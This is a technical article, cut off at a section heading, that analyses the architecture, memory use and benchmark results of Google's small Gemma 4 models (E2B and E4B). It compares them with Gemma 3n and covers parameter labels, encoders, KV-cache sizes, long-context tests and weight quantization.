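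In *I put Ollama on a 4 GB mobile GPU and got 2.5×*, Vasyl describes running E2B on a laptop whose GPU has only 4 GB of memory, using Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp for running models locally. Ollama placed 35 of the model's 36 layers (by its own count) on the GPU, and speed rose from 17 tokens a second on the CPU alone to 39. This is what one would expect if the tables stayed in main memory, but it isn't a clean test, because compression also makes the model much smaller.

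vLLM, which companies use to serve a model to many people at once, may need the tables in GPU memory. Its *Gemma 4 Usage Guide* recommends a GPU with at least 24 GB for either E2B or E4B at 16 bits. The guide's configuration tips explain how to save memory by shortening the context or leaving out the audio encoder, but not how to move the tables off the GPU. Part of the 24 GB is for the KV caches of many users, so the recommendation doesn't prove that the tables are on the GPU. It is still safer to plan memory for the total parameter count.

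Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 E2B* fits this pattern. It lists speeds on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and other devices. For the 8 GB board, its only result is 21.3 tokens a second with llama.cpp. The vLLM results are for the 64 GB and 128 GB boards.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, where the tables are stored depends on how the developer loads the model. Google DeepMind's sample code uses the "auto" setting, which lets the library decide and normally fills the GPU first, so the tables end up in GPU memory if there is enough room. Developers can assign parts of the model to particular devices by hand, but anyone who copies the sample code should expect to need memory for all 5.1 billion parameters.

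MLX is Apple's framework for running models on Macs, where the CPU and GPU share memory as they do on a phone. There, too, the tables would have to stay on disk to save RAM, and it is unclear whether MLX programs leave them there. In *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, ndurner quotes a developer who found that several early compressed MLX versions of Gemma 4 produced gibberish because the conversion had also compressed the PLE parts. The developer's working version compressed only the large matrices in the layers and left everything else at 16 bits. In E2B, the tables would then take up 4.7 GB and the compressed layer weights roughly 1 GB, so most of the memory would go to tables that Google's count excludes.

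### Does the label inform or mislead?

Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* had already named that model's two sizes E2B and E4B "based on effective parameters" and listed their raw parameter counts as 5 billion and 8 billion. In *Gemma 4 Deep Dive*, Hardin (2026) distinguishes effective parameters, those "required to operate the model", from all the parameters it contains.

A developer building a phone app with LiteRT-LM mainly wants to know how fast the model will run and how much RAM it will take from other apps. The effective count is a better guide to both than the total. A label of "5B" would suggest that E2B is about as slow as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters and needs about as much RAM. Raschka, who built both models from scratch in code, agrees in *Per-Layer Embeddings* that their computation is closer to the effective count.

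The label is less helpful to someone choosing a model for a graphics card. The effective count is the number of parameters "required to operate" only when the software handles the tables separately. With vLLM or the Transformers sample code, someone who plans for 2.3 billion parameters may run out of memory, much as Aitherium did with the 26B model. The tables take up storage space in every complete download, whatever the software.

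The effective count also makes E2B look better in comparisons. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says E2B roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B "with 10x less parameters". The claim holds for the effective count, which is about a twelfth of 27 billion, but by total parameters E2B is only about five times smaller. Comparisons with ordinary 2-billion-parameter models have a similar problem, because E2B has another 2.3 billion parameters in tables that may improve its answers. Raschka writes that without a direct test against ordinary models, "we have to take Google's word" that the design is worthwhile.

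Other organizations do not count the models' parameters consistently. Facebook Research lists E2B at 2 billion parameters and E4B at 7.5 billion in one model library, so E4B appears almost four times as large. By either of Google's counts, it is at most twice as large. vLLM's guide calls E2B "effective 2B", but vLLM's setup page, *Google/gemma-4-E2B-it*, labels it "5B".

Google's model card gives both the total and effective parameter counts, and the documentation explains why the models need more memory than their effective size suggests. But the name is often all that a person sees in a download menu, and "E2B" includes only the effective count, whereas "26B A4B" includes both the total and active counts. A name like "5B E2B" would have given phone developers the effective count they need while also showing everyone else the total.

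## What changed from Gemma 3n to Gemma 4

Google introduced the names E2B and E4B in 2025 with Gemma 3n, a generation of Gemma designed for phones. Gemma 4 reuses the names for new models, which still use per-layer embeddings (PLE) but have different depths and widths and new image and audio encoders. The two are also now separate models, whereas Gemma 3n's E2B was part of its E4B.

### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 3n

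Every generation of Gemma has included small models. According to the blog post *Gemma 4 Explained*, Google released the first generation in February 2024, with models of 2 and 7 billion parameters that handled only text, up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Gemma 2 followed in June 2024. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, added image input and a context of 128K tokens in most sizes.

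Google previewed Gemma 3n on 20 May 2025 and released it in full on 26 June. In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) wrote that Google had developed the architecture with the chip makers Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung, and that it would also power the next Gemini Nano. They reported that Gemma 3n started responding about 1.5 times as fast on a phone as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. At the full release, Google said that E2B needed at least 2 GB of memory and E4B at least 3 GB.

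PLE accounts for much of that memory saving. Gemma 3n combined it with several other techniques from Google's research, the most unusual of which was MatFormer.

### MatFormer: a small model inside a large one

Developers normally train each size of a model separately. If the sizes are 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, someone whose phone has room for 3 billion must use the smaller model. *MatFormer* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and three American universities, proposed an alternative. The name is short for "Matryoshka Transformer", after the Russian nesting dolls.

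The method works on the feed-forward network in each layer. Each number in the network's inner layer, called a neuron, has its own row in the matrix W₁ that computes it and in the matrix W₂ that reads it. A smaller network can therefore use only the first m neurons, with σ as the non-linear function:

FFNₘ(x) = σ(x · W₁[first m rows]ᵀ) · W₂[first m rows]

An ordinary model would lose much of its ability if cut this way, because training spreads useful work over all its neurons. MatFormer prepares the model for the cut by training it at four sizes (an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the neurons), with one size picked at random for each training step. The first eighth of the neurons is in every version, so training pushes the most widely useful work there.

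After training, a developer can also choose a different size for each layer, which the researchers call Mix'n'Match. Four sizes and 35 layers give 4³⁵ combinations. The researchers got the best results when the size increased gradually from the early layers to the late ones. A model that split its layers evenly between the two middle sizes was likely to beat an equally large one that mixed the smallest and largest.

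In tests on language models of up to 850 million parameters, all four nested sizes did better than separately trained models of the same sizes. With 55% of the full model's computation, a Mix'n'Match model lost about 1% in accuracy, compared with 2% for the nearest of the four trained sizes. The nested models also worked better as drafters than separately trained small models, because their predictions agreed with the full model's more often. They sped up generation by 14% to 16%, compared with 8% to 10%.

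Gemma 3n applied the idea at several times that scale. According to Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B* and Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B*, both models represent a token with 2,048 numbers, but E2B has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward network and E4B has 16,384. E2B also has 30 layers instead of 35. A Gemma feed-forward network has three matrices, one of which computes a gate, so the networks contain:

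E4B: 3 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 35 ≈ 3.5 billion parameters

E2B: 3 × 2,048 × 8,192 × 30 ≈ 1.5 billion parameters

The difference of 2 billion accounts for essentially all of the gap between the two effective sizes. Google trained E2B inside E4B and published it as a separate download that runs up to twice as fast as E4B. It also released MatFormer Lab, a tool for extracting intermediate-sized models from E4B by varying the number of neurons per layer and skipping some layers. Google said an app could also switch between the E2B and E4B paths while running, but the launch software did not support this.

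### AltUp and LAuReL

AltUp, short for "Alternating Updates", gives each token a longer vector without making the layers wider. Doubling the width of an ordinary layer can nearly quadruple its computation. AltUp instead divides a long vector into blocks, and each layer fully processes only one of them. The layer first predicts every block's new value as a weighted mix of the old blocks, then computes the chosen block's value, and finally corrects all the predictions in proportion to the error in that block's prediction. *Alternating Updates for Efficient Transformers* (Baykal, Cutler and colleagues, 2023) tested this on T5, an older family of Google language models, and matched the accuracy of ordinary models with speedups of up to 87%. Gemma 3n has four blocks of 2,048 numbers. Its updates don't alternate, since the settings in Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* specify the same block for every layer.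 Baykal and colleagues had found that alternating worked better.

LAuReL, the "Learned Augmented Residual Layer", adds a small learned adjustment to the usual sum of a layer's input x and its update f(x), so the result is f(x) + x + BAx. In Gemma 3n, the matrix A compresses x to 64 numbers and the matrix B expands them again, which adds about 262,000 parameters per layer. Menghani, Kumar and Kumar (2024), in *LAUREL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the technique. LAuReL raised the score on MMLU from 49.85 to 51.12, and the score on a reading test called Belebele from 58.40 to 63.23. Scores for translation and for questions about scanned documents barely changed. The technique increased the parameter count by 0.1% and made the model 1% to 2% slower, both on a server and on a phone.

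Gemma 3n also used activation sparsity. In the first ten layers, the feed-forward network kept only the strongest 5% of its neurons' outputs for each token and set the others to zero.

### What Gemma 4 kept and what it left out

| | Gemma 3n (E2B / E4B) | Gemma 4 (E2B / E4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 / 35 | 35 / 42 |
| Model width | 2,048 / 2,048 | 1,536 / 2,560 |
| Context | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
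| PLE | Yes | Yes |
| KV-cache sharing between layers | Yes | Yes |
| Image encoder | MobileNet-V5, 300M parameters | Vision transformer, 150M parameters |
| Audio encoder | 680M parameters | 305M parameters |
| MatFormer | E2B nested in E4B | Not mentioned |
| AltUp and LAuReL | Yes | Not mentioned |

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes PLE "as in Gemma 3n" and doesn't mention MatFormer, AltUp or LAuReL. That omission alone doesn't prove that Google dropped them, but for AltUp and LAuReL, the settings file Google publishes with E4B is better evidence. Both techniques add learned weights and extra steps to every layer, so any program that runs the model has to account for them. Gemma 3n's settings specify the number of AltUp blocks and the size of the LAuReL matrices. The Gemma 4 file has no such entries, and none for activation sparsity.

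MatFormer is harder to rule out from the model's settings because it is a training method, and the finished model runs like any other. Google could in principle have trained smaller models inside E4B, but it has not released or described any.

Google has not explained these choices. The published tests of AltUp and LAuReL compared them with ordinary models of the time, so they can't show whether the techniques would still have helped with Gemma 4's training data and additional layers. Leaving the techniques out makes the models simpler to implement, which matters for open models that volunteers port to many programs.

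### Why the Gemma 4 sizes do not nest

The published specifications contradict the claim in *Gemma 4 Explained* that all four Gemma 4 sizes share one set of weights, with E2B a subset of E4B, E4B a subset of the 26B model, and the 26B model a subset of the 31B. Some descriptions include only the weaker claim that Gemma 4 uses MatFormer, as Gemma 3n does.

The 26B and 31B models cannot contain E2B or E4B, because they have no PLE tables. The 26B model also has only 30 layers, while E2B has 35 and E4B has 42, and a model cut out of another can't have more layers than the original. The 26B model can't be part of the 31B model either, because it has 128 experts in each layer and the 31B model has none.

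The specifications alone don't settle whether Gemma 4's E2B is nested inside E4B. Gemma 3n's two models had the same width, so the smaller could use the larger's matrices with some neurons dropped. In Gemma 4, E2B has a width of 1,536 and E4B has a width of 2,560. The MatFormer paper focuses on nesting feed-forward networks but notes that width could be nested too. E2B also has a global attention layer after every four local ones, while E4B has one after every five.

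Google appears to have trained E2B and E4B separately. The technical report lists a training set-up for each size, with E2B trained on 4,096 of Google's TPU v6e chips and E4B on 6,144, and the data divided differently among them. Under MatFormer, E2B would have come out of E4B's training run instead of needing its own.

With Gemma 3n, a developer could download E4B and extract a smaller model that just fit a particular phone. Gemma 4 offers nothing between 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters. An app that uses E2B on cheaper phones and E4B on better ones has to distribute two complete models. Google also trained a separate small drafting model for each size instead of using a nested one.

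### From a photo to tokens

Gemma 3n's image encoder, MobileNet-V5, was a mostly convolutional network, which processes an image in small neighbourhoods of pixels. Google designed it for speed and measured up to 60 frames a second on a Pixel phone. It took square images of 256, 512 or 768 pixels a side and gave the language model 256 tokens per image. A wide photo or a tall receipt had to be squashed, cropped or padded to fit.

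The encoder in Gemma 4 E2B and E4B is a vision transformer, which applies attention to pieces of an image much as a language model applies it to tokens. It cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. Over 16 layers, every patch can draw information from every other. The encoder then combines each block of 3 × 3 patches into one vector, so each vector passed to the language model covers 48 × 48 pixels.

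The developer sets a maximum number of tokens, N, to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The software scales an image of height H and width W by the factor

f = √(N × 48² / (H × W))

and rounds the new height and width down to multiples of 48. The formula makes the image's area match N squares of 48 × 48 pixels, and the rounding keeps the count from exceeding N.

For a phone photo 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, a budget of 280 tokens allows 280 × 2,304 = 645,120 pixels. The photo has 12 million, so f is √0.05376, or about 0.232. The ideal size is 927 × 696 pixels, which the software rounds down to 912 × 672. That is 19 columns and 14 rows of 48-pixel squares, or 266 tokens. The width-to-height ratio changes by about 2%, from 1.33 to 1.36.

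If the photo shows a printed page with letters 40 pixels high, the budget determines whether they remain legible:

| Budget | Resized photo | Tokens used | Height of a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 432 × 336 | 63 | 4.5 pixels |
| 280 | 912 × 672 | 266 | 9 pixels |
| 1,120 | 1,824 × 1,344 | 1,064 | 18 pixels |

Doubling the height of the letters takes four times as many tokens. The rule also enlarges small images. This adds no detail, but it means a thumbnail uses about as many tokens as a large photo at the same setting.

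The new encoder has half as many parameters as MobileNet-V5. With weights and intermediate results compressed to 8 bits, it needs 200 MB of memory instead of 400 MB. Its delay on newer phone hardware is 44% lower than Gemma 3n's, according to the technical report.

### When more image tokens help

Google tested the models with thinking mode on, at both 280 and 1,120 tokens per image. MMMU Pro has university-level questions about images, MATH-Vision has maths problems with diagrams, and MedXpertQA MM has medical questions. InfographicVQA has questions about posters and charts full of text. OmniDocBench measures errors in converting document pages to text, so lower scores are better.

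| Test | E2B, 280 tokens | E2B, 1,120 tokens | E4B, 280 tokens | E4B, 1,120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro | 43.2 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| MATH-Vision | 53.0 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| MedXpertQA MM | 22.5 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| InfographicVQA | 44.6 | 63.9 | 54.8 | 70.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (lower is better) | 0.496 | 0.290 | 0.307 | 0.181 |

The larger budget made almost no difference on the first three tests, which are hard mostly because of the reasoning they require. It helped much more on the two tests that depend on small print. E2B gained 19 points on InfographicVQA, and both models made about 41% fewer errors on OmniDocBench.

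For documents, the image token budget mattered more than the choice of model. E2B at 1,120 tokens did better than E4B at 280 on both reading tests. At these settings, E2B does roughly twice as much arithmetic to process the image, since it handles four times as many tokens with a little under half the layer weights, but it needs much less memory and generates its answer faster.

The settings Google published with E4B default to 280 tokens per image, so a developer who tries receipt scanning without changing them gets the weaker results. *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, a proposal by lucianommartins on the model's download page, would make the maximum the default for still images. Google DeepMind recommends the higher budgets for documents and small text, and the lower ones for captions, classification and video.

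The technical report compares image results with Gemma 3 27B, not Gemma 3n, so these scores don't measure how much the new encoder improved on MobileNet-V5. At the maximum budget, E4B beats the much larger model on MMMU Pro (52.6 to 49.7), MATH-Vision (59.5 to 46.0) and OmniDocBench (0.181 to 0.365, where lower is better), and roughly ties it on InfographicVQA (70.0 to 70.6). But Gemma 3 27B answered without a thinking mode, so part of E4B's advantage may come from reasoning before it answers.

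### A smaller audio encoder with finer timing

Google changed the audio encoder less than the image encoder. Both generations use a design from Google's Universal Speech Model, a speech recognition system trained on many languages. The encoder measures how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, shortens the sequence with two convolution layers, and passes it through 12 Conformer layers, which combine attention with convolution.

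Gemma 4's version has 305 million parameters, 55% fewer than the 680 million in Gemma 3n. Almost all of the reduction comes from narrower layers. The settings files list a width of 1,536 for Gemma 3n and 1,024 for Gemma 4. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the narrower layers alone would reduce the total to about 302 million (680 million × (1,024 / 1,536)²).

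The file shrank even more, by 78%, from 390 MB to 87 MB. That works out to about 4.6 bits per parameter for Gemma 3n and 2.3 for Gemma 4, so halving the parameters and halving the bits per parameter contributed about equally to the reduction.

Gemma 4's audio encoder is smaller than Gemma 3n's but produces a longer output. Gemma 3n's encoder computed a vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, then shortened the sequence by a factor of four, so the language model received one token per 160 milliseconds. Gemma 4 skips the shortening, so a 30-second clip becomes 750 tokens instead of 188. This gives the language model a more detailed record of the sound, but also four times as many audio tokens to process before it can answer.

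### Speech results against Gemma 3n

For speech, the technical report compares the two generations directly on CoVoST, which tests the translation of recorded speech, here into English. Scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The models first transcribed each recording and then translated the transcript.

| Spoken language | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
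|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 13.9 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 21.9 |
| Japanese | 17.7 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| French | 35.7 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| German | 36.5 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| Italian | 38.5 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 39.2 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Average | 31.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

Both models improved in every language, and the new E2B has a slightly higher average than the old E4B. Chinese and Japanese still score far below the European languages, so an app's translations of speech from either will probably be noticeably rougher.

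On FLEURS, a transcription test in 12 languages, the report gives a relative improvement of 17% for E2B and 12% for E4B. The model card lists average error rates of 0.09 and 0.08, or roughly nine and eight mistakes per hundred words (characters for Chinese, Japanese and Korean).

Google also replaced the language model that turns the encoder's output into text, so the gains can't be credited to the encoder alone. The new models improved even with a smaller encoder.

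The model card gives lower CoVoST scores than the technical report, 33.47 for E2B and 35.54 for E4B, without explaining the difference. The 12B model has a similar gap, with a score of 38.5 without Chinese on the card and an average of 41.5 for six languages other than Chinese in the report. Since all three models score two to three points lower on the card, Google probably used a different prompt or selection of languages for it. The report's figures are the right ones for comparisons with Gemma 3n because the report lists both generations under the same conditions. Comparing the card's figures with the report's Gemma 3n scores would cut E4B's gain from 3.5 points to less than one.

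### Thirty seconds of sound, sixty of video

Gemma 4's model card still limits each audio clip to 30 seconds, the same as at Gemma 3n's launch. Google had said in 2025 that the encoder could handle recordings of any length after more training on long audio, and had promised versions that would do so. For now, an app has to cut a ten-minute voice memo into at least 20 clips and join the transcripts, and a word that falls on a cut may be lost. The whole memo would fit in the context window, taking up only 15,000 of its 128K tokens.

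A minute of video, the maximum, takes up at most 4,200 tokens at one frame per second and the default 70 tokens per frame. At 1,120 tokens per frame, it could take up 67,200, more than half of the context. The low setting makes video practical but leaves small text in the picture unreadable, and the model can't detect anything that happens entirely between two frames.

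## Long inputs and the memory they take

Every token of text, image or sound adds to the KV cache, which takes up memory on top of the model's weights. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the input:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and a key-value head is one set of keys and values within a layer. *TierKV* (2026) gives this formula for phones and puts the cache of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, at more than 4 GB for 131,000 tokens. Android can shut an app down for exceeding its memory limit, even briefly.

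Long inputs also build up in ordinary use. When an assistant works with someone's messages and email, keeping the cache between requests avoids processing the same history again. *mzCache* (2026) notes that a single email thread easily exceeds 1,000 tokens and that a day of such requests can bring the context close to its limit.

At 131,000 tokens and the same 16-bit precision, E2B's cache takes about 0.8 GB, a fifth of the Llama model's, although E2B is the larger model. Part of the saving comes from sharing key-value heads within each layer. E2B computes eight queries per token in every layer, and all eight share one key-value head, according to AI Engineer. E4B has two key-value heads for its eight queries.

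### Local and global layers

E2B and E4B each have seven global layers. Each global layer follows four local layers in E2B and five in E4B. A local layer can discard the keys and values of tokens outside its 512-token window, so its part of the cache stops growing after about a page of text. Only the global layers have to keep keys and values for the whole input.

Information from outside the window can still travel through local layers in steps. A token 700 positions back is out of reach, but a token halfway between can pick up its information in one layer and pass it on in the next. *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4* compares this to a game of telephone, in which the message weakens with each step. The global layers provide a direct route. The last layer is global in every Gemma 4 model but was local in Gemma 3 4B.

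### Layers that reuse earlier keys and values

The last 20 of E2B's 35 layers and the last 18 of E4B's 42 don't compute their own keys and values. Raschka explains that each reuses those from the nearest earlier layer of the same type, local or global, that does compute them. In E2B, global layers 20, 25, 30 and 35 use the keys and values from layer 15, and the local layers after layer 15 use those from layer 14. Every layer still computes its own queries, so layers that share keys and values can attend to different tokens.

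Raschka estimates that this sharing saves E2B about 2.7 GB of memory at full context and 16-bit precision, but his estimate assumes every layer keeps the whole input. Accounting for the 512-token window reduces the saving to about 1.1 GB, nearly all of it from the four global layers.

Sharing reduces how much data the phone stores but not how much it reads, because each of the seven global layers compares its own queries with all the stored keys, and the processor has to read those keys from RAM again for each layer. With 32,000 tokens in context and one byte per number, E2B stores 98 MB for its global layers but reads about 229 MB for every token it generates.

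Sharing also lowers quality somewhat, because a layer that computed its own keys and values could store information more useful to that layer. Raschka cites earlier research that found little loss in small models. Google has not published a version of E2B or E4B without sharing, so the loss in these models is unknown.

### Position encoding over long distances

Attention compares queries and keys by their content, so the model needs some other way to represent word order. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, one pair adds this to the match between them:

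contribution = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here φ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation, and θ is how far that pair turns per token. The result depends on the distance between the tokens, m − n, not on where they are in the text. Each pair has its own θ. Fast pairs are sensitive to small differences in position, while slow pairs barely change from one token to the next, so models tend to use the slow pairs for meaning.

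Even slow rotations add up over long distances. With the settings Google uses in global layers, a pair in the middle of the range would turn by a thousandth of a radian per token. That hardly matters over 50 tokens, but over 3,000 it comes to almost half a turn, which makes the pair's contribution negative even when the query and key point in exactly the same direction.

Google therefore uses p-RoPE in Gemma 4's global layers, which rotates only the fastest quarter of the pairs. A global head in E2B or E4B has 512 numbers, or 256 pairs, of which 64 rotate. The slowest of those 64 completes a turn in about 190 tokens. The other 192 pairs have a θ of zero, so they match on content alone, regardless of distance. Local layers rotate every pair, since they never attend to anything more than 512 tokens back.

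### A memory saving the small models don't get

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Gemma 4's design cuts the global part of the KV cache by up to 37.5%. That figure depends on a technique the report calls "values = keys", which E2B and E4B don't use.

*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) explains how it works in the 31B model. That model's global layers compute one vector of 512 numbers per head and use it as the value. The key is the same vector multiplied by fixed weights, with p-RoPE applied to 128 of the numbers. The key's other 384 numbers can be recovered from the value, so the cache needs 512 + 128 = 640 numbers instead of 1,024, or 37.5% fewer. Even for this model, the open-source server programs that Bainsla checked still stored all 1,024.

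The global layers of E2B and E4B do not use unified keys and values, according to the technical report and Bainsla. The settings files that Google published also have the option switched off for both models. Google DeepMind's model card is therefore wrong, or at least too general, when it says that "global layers feature unified Keys and Values" without making an exception for the small models. In E2B and E4B, p-RoPE helps with long distances but saves no memory.

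### The cache for 32,000 tokens

The settings files contain everything needed to work out the cache. E2B has three global layers that store their own keys and values, with one head of 512 numbers each. E4B has four, with two heads each. At one byte per number, the global layers need:

E2B: 2 × 3 × 1 × 512 × 32,000 ≈ 98 MB

E4B: 2 × 4 × 2 × 512 × 32,000 ≈ 262 MB

The local layers have a head dimension of 256 and keep 512 tokens. E2B has 12 local layers that store their own keys and values, which adds 3 MB of memory. E4B has 20, which adds 10 MB. The table shows how much memory each part of the design saves.

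| Cache for 32,000 tokens at one byte per number | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every query, layer and token | 5.5 GB | 6.4 GB |
| Queries in a layer share key-value heads | 0.69 GB | 1.61 GB |
| Local layers keep only 512 tokens | 0.24 GB | 0.48 GB |
| Later layers reuse earlier keys and values | 0.10 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Figure in the technical report | 0.05 GB | 0.14 GB |

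The technical report's figures are about half the calculated ones, although both assume 8-bit numbers. The two would match if Google had counted each global key and value as a single vector, as if the small models used the "values = keys" technique. The same assumption gives about 1.07 GB for the 31B model, close to the report's 1.10 GB, while separate keys and values would give 1.73 GB. Google may have applied one formula to the whole family.

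Alternatively, the phone versions may store the cache in fewer bits. A copy of Google's description of them on FriendliAI mentions "optimized KV caches" without explaining the term. Four bits per number would also halve the total, but the report labels its figures as 8-bit. A developer should plan for 0.10 and 0.27 GB until Google explains the difference.

The key-value cache is small by the standards of language models. At 8 bits per value, each additional token takes about 3 KB in E2B and 8 KB in E4B. A full context of 128K tokens would take 0.41 GB in E2B and 1.08 GB in E4B, or twice that at 16 bits.

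Measured memory rises somewhat faster than the cache alone would explain. In one test of E4B on oMLX, a site where people submit results from their own Macs, peak memory rose from 7.9 GB with 1,000 tokens of context to 8.7 GB with 32,000. A 16-bit cache accounts for about 0.5 GB of that increase, and temporary working memory during prefill may account for the rest. Generation slowed from 19.5 to 14.1 tokens a second, as expected when the model has to read more of the cache for each token.

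### How much context phone software allows

Most phone apps can't use the full 128K tokens. Google's LiteRT-LM version of E2B supports up to 32K, according to its model card on Hugging Face, and E4B has the same limit. That is about 24,000 English words, enough for a long report but not for most novels. Google ran its published speed tests for this version with a context of 2,048 tokens.

Other conversions have lower context limits. *Gemma 4 E2B Core AI*, a third-party version for Apple devices, comes in two builds, with fixed contexts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The 4,096-token build can't hold four images at the finest setting along with a question and an answer.

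### How well the models use a long input

A model's context limit is the most text it can accept, which can be much more than it uses well. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that some small models that scored well on short inputs got much worse as inputs grew, while others, such as Qwen3-4B, declined only a little.

Google's results for Gemma 4 show a similar split between E2B and E4B. Higher scores are better on all of these tests, but the scales differ.

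| Test | Input length | E2B | E4B | 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 32K | 83.0 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 91.1 |
| RULER | 128K | 70.4 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 66.0 |
| LOFT text retrieval | 128K | 50.5 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 8.6 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 128K | 19.1 | 25.4 | 66.4 | 13.5 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128K | 4.1 | 50.9 | 82.3 | 32.8 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | About 128K | 15.4 | 37.8 | 52.9 | 41.0 |
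| MTOB, Kalamang to English | About 128K | 28.2 | 34.6 | 48.6 | 31.2 |

RULER is the easiest of these tests. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) describes its 13 tasks, which include finding facts hidden in unrelated text, following a chain of variable assignments, picking out the most common words, and answering questions among distracting passages. E4B does nearly as well as the 31B model at 32K tokens and loses about nine points at 128K. E2B already misses about one answer in six at 32K, the maximum LiteRT-LM allows.

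*BFLA* (2026) independently tested E4B on 500 examples of each RULER task at each length. The model scored 94.6 at 32K, 91.9 at 64K and 86.2 at 128K, within a point of Google's results where the lengths match. The decline is gradual. The paper's own method, which makes attention skip blocks of the input, raised the 128K score to 88.8, mostly by improving results on the common-words task. Having more text to attend to can therefore itself contribute to E4B's lower scores on long inputs.

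LOFT tests whether a model can find the documents relevant to a question when the whole collection is in the prompt. E2B finds about half of the relevant documents, and E4B finds somewhat more. Both find far more than Gemma 3 27B does.

MRCR is harder because the wrong answers look like the right one. In a long conversation, the user makes nearly the same request eight times, such as asking for a poem about the same subject, and the model has to reproduce one specified reply. A model that found all eight replies and chose one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. E2B scores 19.1 and E4B scores 25.4, not far above that, even with thinking mode on. An app shouldn't rely on either model to tell similar entries apart in a long history, such as the third of several revised quotes from the same supplier.

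GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of connections between points in a network and asks, for example, which points can be reached in a given number of steps. The model has to find each connection and use it to decide what to look up next. E4B scores 50.9, while E2B scores only 4.1. This gap may have more to do with reasoning than with length. Google ran the test with thinking mode off, so the models had to work through the network without a reasoning trace. It gives no scores for short lists, which would separate the two causes.

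MTOB tests whether a model can learn to translate sentences between Kalamang and English from a Kalamang grammar book in its prompt. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, so the model can't rely much on its training. The score measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one. E2B scores 15.4 for translation into Kalamang, which suggests that it learns little from the half of the book that fits in its context. Its score into English is higher, but any fluent English sentence shares some letter sequences with the right answer. E4B scores 37.8 into Kalamang, much higher than E2B but below Gemma 3 27B. This is the one exception to the technical report's general statement that E4B outperforms Gemma 3 27B on long inputs.

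For an app built on E2B, it is usually safer to search a long document first and give the model only the relevant passages. E4B can handle simple lookups in a full 32K-token document, but it is less reliable on tasks that combine information from many parts of it.

Another approach lets the model choose the passages. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divided long inputs into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and told the model to name the chunk it needed. The software then limited the global layers to that chunk until the model named another. Over 15 long-input tasks, the 31B model's global layers read 46% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

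E4B kept 29% of its normal accuracy with this method. Only 58% of its requests named a valid chunk, compared with 98.7% for the 31B model, so much of the loss came from failing to follow the required format rather than misreading the text. Ho and colleagues used prompting alone and suggest that further training could help. The method also leaves the full cache in memory, so even if it worked on E4B, it would reduce reading time but not the RAM an app needs.

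## Compression and speed on real devices

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists E2B's KV cache at 0.05 GB for 32,000 tokens at 8 bits per number, but calculating it from the model's settings gives about 0.1 GB. The weights take up far more memory, so compressing them saves the most, and it also speeds up decode.

### Rounding weights to a few bits

A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can have only 16. Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and stores one scale for a whole group of weights. To compress a weight, the software divides it by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. To use the weight, it multiplies the code by the scale again. With a scale of 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits, four example weights come out like this:

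| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.14 | −0.70 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 4-bit code | 1 | −7 | 3 | 0 |
| Restored from 4 bits | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2-bit code | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Restored from 2 bits | 0 | −0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |

At 4 bits, rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.05. At 2 bits, only four codes are available, from −2 to 1, so the steps must be much wider to reach −0.70. The first and fourth weights round to zero.

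A single large weight makes rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the group also contained 2.8, the 4-bit scale would have to rise to 0.4, and 0.14 would round to zero. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but there are more scales to store. The widely used Q4_0 format stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits.

### Training with the rounding switched on

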